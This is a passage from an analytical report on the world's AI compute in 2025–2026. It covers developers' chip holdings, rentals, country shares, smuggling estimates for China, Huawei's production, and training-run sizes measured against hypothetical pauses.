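OpenAI's figure probably leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might raise the figure by as much as 25%, but OpenAI can't move them to a training run. Anthropic's figure includes similar chips at its cloud partners, perhaps a tenth of its total, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was therefore probably a little larger than the table shows, at least in chips that each company could redirect.

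### What the other chips do

The five developers probably had less than half of the computing power running at the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, they had 6.13 million of the roughly 16 million H100e running, or 38%. If it takes two quarters, they had about 5.6 million of 12 million, or 47%. Their total is lower in the second case because fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would have been running, which reduces the estimates for the two companies' laboratories to roughly 1.26 and 0.84 million.

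The main reason is that many buyers of AI chips have other uses for them. Meta earns a great deal of money from large neural networks that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These networks and the rest of Meta's core business probably used about 0.8 million H100e of its running chips. At Google, about 1.8 million H100e served cloud customers, search, advertising and other products. Some of those cloud customers, including Anthropic, are frontier developers, so the five developers' total already includes part of the 1.8 million.

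That leaves at least 7 million H100e for other users, and nobody has published a full breakdown. Epoch AI suggests that smaller developers of language models use some of them, as do companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others use chips to generate images and video, or for biology and robotics. Hyperscalers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting those chips might raise the frontier developers' share by as much as 5% of the world total.

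This share has grown from 30% at the end of 2024, when the same five had about 1.46 million of the 4.9 million H100e then running. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that their computing power could grow only as fast as factories make chips. The example assumes that both companies can keep paying for a fourfold increase every year, which would require extraordinary revenue.

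### Rentals move chips faster than construction

A developer can also rent chips that another company has already installed. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, whose own laboratory competes with Anthropic's. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's stock market listing prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic was to receive the capacity in stages during May and June. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

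*SpaceX*, by robonomics, quotes a revised prospectus that puts the number of chips at about 325,000. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 of these, equal to 276,000 H100e. If the other 95,000 are Blackwell chips, the whole rental comes to about 520,000 H100e. Anthropic thus added more than 40% to the computing power it had at the end of 2025, within about two months and without anyone making new chips for it. A new data center of that size would have taken a year or more to build.

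Anthropic paid a premium for this speed. Its rent works out to about $3.30 per H100e per hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year rentals in August 2025.

Google has also rented chips from SpaceX, even though it owns more AI chips than anyone else. It is paying $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, which works out to $4.50 an hour per H100e. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in the two data centers in mid-2026. Both rentals together would leave about 0.6 million for its own laboratory, although SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2.

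SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). At the full monthly rate, Anthropic's original contract would account for about half of that revenue. Anthropic has since signed more deals with SpaceX, and they now allow for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

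### The position in late 2026

Epoch AI's table of users stops at December 2025, but spending gives a rough idea of what has happened since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Li found that the computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so both companies are probably still gaining share.

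Converting Anthropic's spending into a number of chips requires a price. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it had roughly 1.2 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.15 per H100e-hour. It now pays more on average because rents have risen and the SpaceX chips are expensive.

- Spending per hour: $40 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $4.6 million
- At $1.15 per H100e-hour: 4.0 million H100e
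- At $2.00 per H100e-hour: 2.3 million H100e

Anthropic therefore probably had about 3 million H100e in the third quarter, with a range of 2.3 to 4 million. If installation takes one quarter, about 31 million were running worldwide by the end of September, which would put Anthropic's share between 7% and 13%.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If its computing capacity also tripled, it would have about 5.2 million H100e at the end of 2026, or 13% of the roughly 39 million that should then be running. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, which would raise OpenAI's total, while higher rents would lower it.

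Anthropic owns little of the computing hardware it uses, according to its stock market filings. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Its computing costs in the second quarter were $5.6 billion. Anthropic has also begun to lease data centers directly, through partners that find the land and power and manage the buildings, so that it depends less on cloud companies that compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that those companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

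Anthropic has promised far larger amounts for future years. In April 2026 it agreed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had promised minimum payments to three cloud companies, which it owes even if it never uses the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its total purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion.

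These totals can't be converted into today's chips, because much of the capacity doesn't exist yet. The payments due soonest are a better guide to the coming year. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 2026, about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter spending. It could also sign more short-term rentals like the one with SpaceX.

### What pooling would take

No developer had more than about 15% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, and the same is probably true a year later. Each developer also needs much of its share for inference and experiments. A training run that used most of the world's stock would therefore need chips that other companies own or have already rented.

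Google could have roughly doubled DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025, to about 3.4 million H100e, or 21% of the running total, by taking back every chip from its cloud customers and other products. It would have had to break its contracts with those customers and neglect its advertising business. Merging all five developers' chips would have given 38% of the running total.

Renting the rest would be expensive but conceivable. Ten million H100e for 90 days would cost about $43 billion at $2.00 an hour, and about $71 billion at the price Anthropic agreed with SpaceX. The first figure is less than OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. But prices would rise steeply if one buyer wanted so much at once, and most of the chips wouldn't be for rent, because their owners need them or other customers have them on multi-year contracts.

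Buying data centers would bring the same problem, since the tenants' contracts would normally remain in force. A government could instead requisition the chips, if it had the legal power and accepted the disruption to everyone who relies on them. This would be easiest for the United States, which could reach about 70% of the stock, minus any chips kept abroad, by dealing with only five companies.

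## In which countries is the compute?

Of the AI computing power that chipmakers have delivered since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These shares come from the AI Chip Imports explorer, a database that Epoch AI released in October 2026. Applying them to the sold stock of about 31 million H100e in mid-2026 gives roughly 22 million in the United States, 3 million in China and 5.6 million everywhere else.

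### Following chips out of Taiwan

The explorer relies on customs records. These are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Packaging joins a processor and its memory into a finished chip. Exporters then have to declare the chips when they ship them abroad, and Taiwan's trade partners record the same goods when they arrive.

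Many chips don't go straight to a data center. They may go first to a factory in another country that builds them into servers, and the servers then cross a border of their own. In outline, the calculation for each country is therefore:

$$\text{chips that stay} = \text{imports} + \text{domestic production} - \text{exports}$$

Domestic production matters mainly for China, because Huawei's chips never pass through Taiwanese customs as finished products. Epoch AI adds them from separate production data.

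Customs forms list goods by broad category and value but rarely name the chip, so analysts have to infer the model from prices and dates, much as they do with Nvidia's revenue. The forms also don't show who uses a server after it arrives, and smugglers may falsify them.

The American share is rising. 何 reports that 78% of the compute sold in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, which is nearly 9 million of the roughly 11 million H100e sold worldwide. Subtracting these sales from the totals leaves an American share of about 68% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the United States held about 75% of frontier AI capacity at that date. The seven-point difference gives some idea of how much a country's share depends on the method and on which chips are counted.

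Before the customs data were available, researchers had to add up individual sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, did this for about 500 clusters. It found that the United States had about 75% of their combined performance in early 2025 and China had 15%. But it could include only publicly reported clusters, and it covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Chinese owners disclose especially little, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used the data described the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

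The old shares are close to the new ones, but the drop from 15% to 10% doesn't show that China's share fell, because a sample that small could easily have contained too many or too few Chinese clusters.

### Why China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the computing power

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power. The average chip in China therefore has 10 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.56 times the computing power of the world average. The average chip outside China has 90 ÷ 82 ≈ 1.10 times the world average, which makes it about twice as powerful as the average chip in China.

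Most of the difference comes from American export controls, which have limited the speed of the chips that companies can sell to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by a newsletter on Chinese technology to count every chip the country can use, shows how this worked:

- Until the first controls, China could buy the A100, and bought about 198,000.
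- For the next year it could buy the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower links between chips. It bought about 237,000.
- In October 2023 the United States restricted arithmetic speed much more tightly. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 and sold China nearly 1.5 million of them before a ban in April 2025.

Those 1.5 million H20s amount to only 224,000 H100e. But they have a lot of fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving users. China's 10% share therefore understates how many AI systems the country could run.

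The rules have since loosened on paper. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2026 that a new American rule could permit exports of up to one million chips to China, most of them H200s, which count as one H100e each. Together, those chips would have about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year.

The Chinese government has been slow to let H200s in. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. If all the stored chips crossed the border, the mainland could gain 600,000 H100e, a fifth of China's estimated total.

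### Where chips stand, who owns them and who rents them

A country's compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities of a country's companies from the activities on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine of the recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location is enough to show that a government has control.

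Malaysia has some of the clearest cases of chips that are located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a company from a third. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Customs records list such chips in Malaysia, and Epoch AI's ownership figures count them as belonging to the American cloud company, although a Chinese developer uses them. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. Under a plan announced in May 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, which would put American-run computing under another government's jurisdiction.

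ChinaTalk estimates how much computing power Chinese companies could use from each source around the end of 2025:

| Source | Million H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

The first three rows add up to 1.8 million H100e inside China, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by then, close to the customs-based share. Including rentals raises the share to 14%. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies had only about 1.0 million, or 5%, which is too low to include much beyond legal imports and Huawei's chips. China's share at the end of 2025 could be 5%, 9% or 14%, depending on the definition.

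ChinaTalk separately estimated the total from the computing power that China's AI models would need for training and serving users, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations involve a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten.

Another rough check comes from a Chinese government speech, cited in a reader's comment under the article, that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s (1.59 × 10^21 FLOP/s) at the end of 2025. If that is 16-bit speed, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, which is a little below ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China, but it equals only 0.8 million if it is 8-bit speed.

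The row for rentals is the most uncertain. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. Rentals are mostly legal because export controls apply to moving chips. As of April 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia without breaking American rules if it passed checks on its identity and purpose.

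Sources also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Another reader objected that the distance between China and the data center would not be a great obstacle. This seems right, because the heavy data exchange is between chips inside the building, so a developer in Beijing can start a run in Johor and monitor it remotely. Delay would matter if the developer tried to combine chips in Johor with chips in China on the same run. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a more likely barrier.

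In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to DIGITIMES's *美國限制中國AI算力外援 星馬資料中心遭波及* (2026). The requirement could slow the growth of overseas sites that serve Chinese customers, but it doesn't affect servers already installed there.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the computing power inside the country. No one can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI combined two estimates.

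The diversion estimate starts from nearly 300,000 H100e of chips that, according to indictments and press investigations, disappeared on their way to lawful buyers. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of them. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so, equal to 111,000 H100e, are unaccounted for.

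Some of these chips may never have reached China, while many other cases have surely gone unnoticed. Epoch AI's middle guess is that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this guess. Suppose that half of the 300,000 H100e reached China:

- 25% detected: 150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000 H100e
- 10% detected: 1.5 million H100e
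- 80% detected: about 190,000 H100e

The full model gives 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate instead starts with dealers who sell restricted chips inside China. Reporters found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024, and some dealers described orders of hundreds or thousands of chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely volume of each, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result was about 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval.

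ChinaTalk's similar result is weaker confirmation than a fully independent estimate would be. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model for its resale estimate. ChinaTalk also raised its 2025 figure by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after news of a single indictment, in the Supermicro case. The two publications are closer on the number of chips, at 378,000 and 466,000, than on their computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that more of them were Blackwells.

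*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for the illicit-trade research group C4ADS, traces some of the routes that restricted chips take. Chinese government records show universities acquiring the chips, and trade data shows shipments passing through Southeast Asia.

Trade records contain another sign of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because a company shipping export-controlled chips from Malaysia has a strong reason to hide them from customs, while a Chinese importer has little reason to, since selling the chips is legal inside China.

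It isn't proof, however. Importing countries commonly record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent. If a server was built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore, China could record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded it as an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also have contained H20s, which were legal until April 2025, or no AI chips at all.

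If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of restricted chips, it would amount to about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling, and it can't be added to that estimate because the gap may include Megaspeed's missing chips, which also went to Malaysia.

### Huawei's output and the Horinger site

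China's own production is also hard to estimate. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 older 910B chips by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Together they equal about 0.9 million H100e. By ChinaTalk's count, 0.2 million H100e more had come from nine smaller Chinese makers, the largest of which was Alibaba's chip division.

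Estimates of China's chip production in 2026 vary widely. IFP's comparison with the H200 rule implies that China could make only about 250,000 H100e during the year, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei alone sold in 2025. Different assumptions about Huawei's remaining stocks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to the processor, may explain part of the difference. China can't yet make much of this memory and export controls restrict foreign supplies, so estimates of how many chips it can make depend heavily on those stocks.

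Huawei is far behind Nvidia on any of these estimates. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output, because its chips would still do much less arithmetic per gigabyte of memory.

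Cottier and Bye checked the sales figures against one site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building and estimate their size. This shows how much heat the building can remove, and so how much electricity its computers can use. One zone had almost no cooling equipment, so they ruled it out as a site for AI chips. Four other buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapor above a cooling tower and colored smears in the images where fans were turning suggest that three of the four were already running in August 2026.

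To convert power into a number of chips, the study assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. On that assumption, the three buildings hold about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. The 910C chips are about 11% of all those Huawei had sold, a plausible share for one of its flagship sites. The result is consistent with the sales estimates but can't confirm them, because it is imprecise and because the study used the same sales data to decide which chips were in the buildings.

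Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts for the campus's 81,000 H100e, or about 2,100 watts each. That is twice what the average Nvidia chip needed at the end of 2025. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use is more an expense than a hard limit. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If so, no single site holds more than a few percent of the computing power in China. The developer DeepSeek plans a larger site of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's current ratio of chips to power, the site would eventually hold nearly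 500,000 H100e, less than half of what Colossus 2 has now.

### If one country paused alone

Suppose that a pause covers every chip on a country's territory and nothing else. The customs shares and the mid-2026 stock give the computing power that would remain outside it:

| Who pauses | Sold stock outside the pause (million H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 8.7 | 6–11 |
| China alone | 28 | 21–35 |
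| Every country except China | 3 | 2–4 |

The ranges in the first two rows reflect the uncertainty in the world total. The range for China is a judgment that also allows for smuggling and Huawei's output. If installation takes three months, about a fifth of each amount wasn't yet running in mid-2026.

A pause in the United States alone would leave a great deal of computing power in other countries. The 8.7 million H100e outside the United States were about five times what OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025. About 3 million of them were in China, roughly as many as Anthropic was probably using in the third quarter of 2026. The rest belonged to many owners in many countries. The stock outside the United States grew by about 2.5 million H100e in the first half of 2026.

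American developers could rent some of those chips if the pause applied only to American territory. A rule that also bound American companies abroad would prevent this and would cover the data centers that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run in other countries. It would leave fewer than 8.7 million H100e available, but customs records don't identify owners, so they can't show how many fewer.

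How rentals are treated matters even more if every country except China pauses. Chinese companies were probably renting about 1 million H100e abroad around the end of 2025. If the host countries let them keep training on those chips, the companies would have about 4 million H100e to work with instead of 3 million.

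## How large are the biggest training runs so far?

Even 4 million H100e is far more than any developer is known to have used for one training run. As of September 2026, the largest run in Epoch AI's records was the one that produced Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30% utilization, 110,000 H100e could do that much computation in 90 days.

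OpenAI has probably since done a larger training run than Grok 4's. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures from October 2026 that put the training of GPT-6 Astra at "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 10^27. By the same figures, GPT-1 took 18 quintillion calculations in 2018 and GPT-6 Astra took fifty million times as many, or 9 × 10^26, which is less than twice Grok 4's total.

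Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, and most of the available figures are outsiders' estimates. If the figure for the largest run is wrong by a factor of two, the headroom and any predicted jump will be wrong by the same factor.

### How outsiders estimate a run

The most direct method is to count the arithmetic. Training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations in all:

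$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Frontier developers have mostly stopped publishing such details. A parameter count alone can also mislead, because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the compute estimate.

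Musk said in April 2026 that SpaceXAI was training seven models on Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). He hasn't said which model will become Grok 5, which was still unreleased in early December. If the 6-trillion-parameter model trains on 100 trillion tokens and uses every parameter for every token, the run takes 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times as much as Grok 4. If it instead uses one parameter in eight for each token, the run takes 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4.

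Analysts who don't know a model's parameter and token counts can estimate its training compute from the number of chips and the training time. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimates that training lasted 90 to 165 days. If OpenAI reached 20% of the chips' peak 8-bit performance, the run used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the low end of both ranges and 5.6 × 10^26 at the high end. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but rough figures for the cluster and dates still leave a wide range.

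The Grok 4 estimate is of this kind. Epoch AI took what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up since, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. That equals 100,000 H100s working for 102 days, and would cost about $490 million at rental prices of around $2 per H100-hour. To perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that many hours, the chips would have to run at about 29% of their 8-bit peak, which is unremarkable. The two figures are therefore consistent, but this doesn't confirm either one, since both depend largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

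Training compute can also be estimated from cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 an hour, $30 million would rent H100s for 15 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 20% of their 8-bit peak, they would perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26.

Without such a clue, analysts can only compare the model with others. They may compare its benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is better known, or consider where it ranks in its developer's range. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, partly because it was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but labels the estimate speculative.

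Benchmark scores are an especially poor guide to the size of a training run when training methods are changing. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4o gets 127 and its later model o3 gets 149, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Yet Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o or its smaller version, with only 1% to 30% more training compute. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger training run than either, scores 137. Inferring size from these scores would make o3's run seem the largest of the three.

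### Most Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. Some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stages of training, according to a clarification by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

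A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 22,000 H100e for 90 days, which is less than 2% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

"Most" leaves room for larger runs among Anthropic's strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post who has published detailed estimates of model sizes, thinks that Mythos and Fable, the company's top models, probably took more than 10^26. Nesov had earlier put the Claude Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26, partly by inferring the model's size from its price and a plausible profit margin. Nesov now suspects that the chips do less useful work per hour when serving users than the estimate assumed, that Anthropic trained in 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, and that it used about 25,000 H100s' worth of computing power instead of 50,000. The original assumptions each seemed reasonable, but together they made the estimate at least three times too high.

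Kaplan's statement is a reason to expect that estimates like the one for Grok 4 are too high, and the true figure for Grok 4 could well be 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because Kaplan was writing about Claude and the Grok 4 estimate depends more on chips and time than on how capable the model is. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra supports a higher number. A reasonable baseline for late 2026 is therefore 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Using the top of this range instead of the bottom halves the headroom.

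Larger runs are probably close. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, down from an earlier guess of 6 × 10^27. According to 机器之心, Anthropic announced in November that it would delay that model's pretraining by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

The disclosure also matters for the law, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP, and most of the year's Claude models fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

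### Reinforcement learning blurs the size of a run

Developers train a language model first to predict text (pretraining) and then to solve problems and behave as an assistant (post-training, which includes reinforcement learning). Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An estimate of training compute that left out post-training was therefore only about 1% too low.

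Then researchers found ways to make much more reinforcement learning worthwhile, which led to "reasoning models" such as o3. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training could perform as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training. Developers then scaled up post-training very quickly. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months.

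The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count than the compute used in pretraining, because reinforcement learning mostly involves generating text, which uses less of a chip's peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of peak speed, and reinforcement learning 20% at most and often far less. An hour of reinforcement learning therefore adds fewer FLOP than an hour of pretraining on the same chip.

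When a developer announces that it used "as much compute" for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it could mean as much arithmetic or as many chip-hours, and developers often don't specify which in public. If pretraining took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same amount of arithmetic would bring the total to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, while the same number of chip-hours at a third of the utilization would bring it to only 4 × 10^26. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 lies between these totals.

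It can also be unclear where a run starts and ends. Denain and Wu add up a model's own pretraining and post-training. If a developer releases both a base model and a version with further training, they count the base model only once. But a developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that trained the larger one, and there's no agreed answer. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining existing models and release new versions along the way. Fable 5.2, for example, might be Fable 5 with more training. If so, adding the two models' totals would count the shared training twice.

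### Final runs use a small part of the compute

Developers use only a small share of their compute for the runs that produce their models, judging by OpenAI's spending in 2024. According to press reports that Epoch AI draws on, OpenAI told investors that it would spend $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, so it counts $2 billion for research in 2024 and $5 billion for research and development (R&D) altogether. Using ranges such as the ones above for GPT-4.5, it estimates that the final runs for all the released models cost about $480 million.

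The other nine-tenths of R&D went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released. The spending figures date from September 2024 and include projections for the last months of the year, so they are approximate.

One company in one year could be an exception. But when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai prepared to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on R&D compute, and Denain and Wu could repeat the comparison:

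| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends a good deal on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between them, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation.

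Smaller companies might need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders which methods work. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell whether it is generally true.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, while R&D took the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute, they used around 5% of the company's total compute in 2025.

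### OpenAI could repeat Grok 4 in five days

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.743 million H100e. Suppose it had put all of them to work on a copy of Grok 4's run at 35% utilization, slightly above the middle value of 30%:

- Combined peak speed: 1.743 million × 1.979 × 10^15 = 3.45 × 10^21 FLOP/s
- Speed at 35% utilization: 1.21 × 10^21 FLOP/s
- Work in one day: 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP
- Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP: about 4.8 days

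The run would take 3.8 to 6.7 days across Epoch AI's 90% range for the number of chips. At 20% utilization, it would take 8.4 days. At 35% utilization, GPT-6 Astra's 9 × 10^26 FLOP would take about nine days, and most 2026 Claude models would take less than one day each.

OpenAI could not have done this in practice, because its chips were of different kinds and spread across many sites. A single site is a more realistic test. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center operating in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that data center could have repeated Grok 4's training run in five or six weeks. Lee expected Colossus 2 to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026.

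The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done 9.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, 19 times as much as Grok 4's training run. Much larger training runs are therefore already possible, without any pause.

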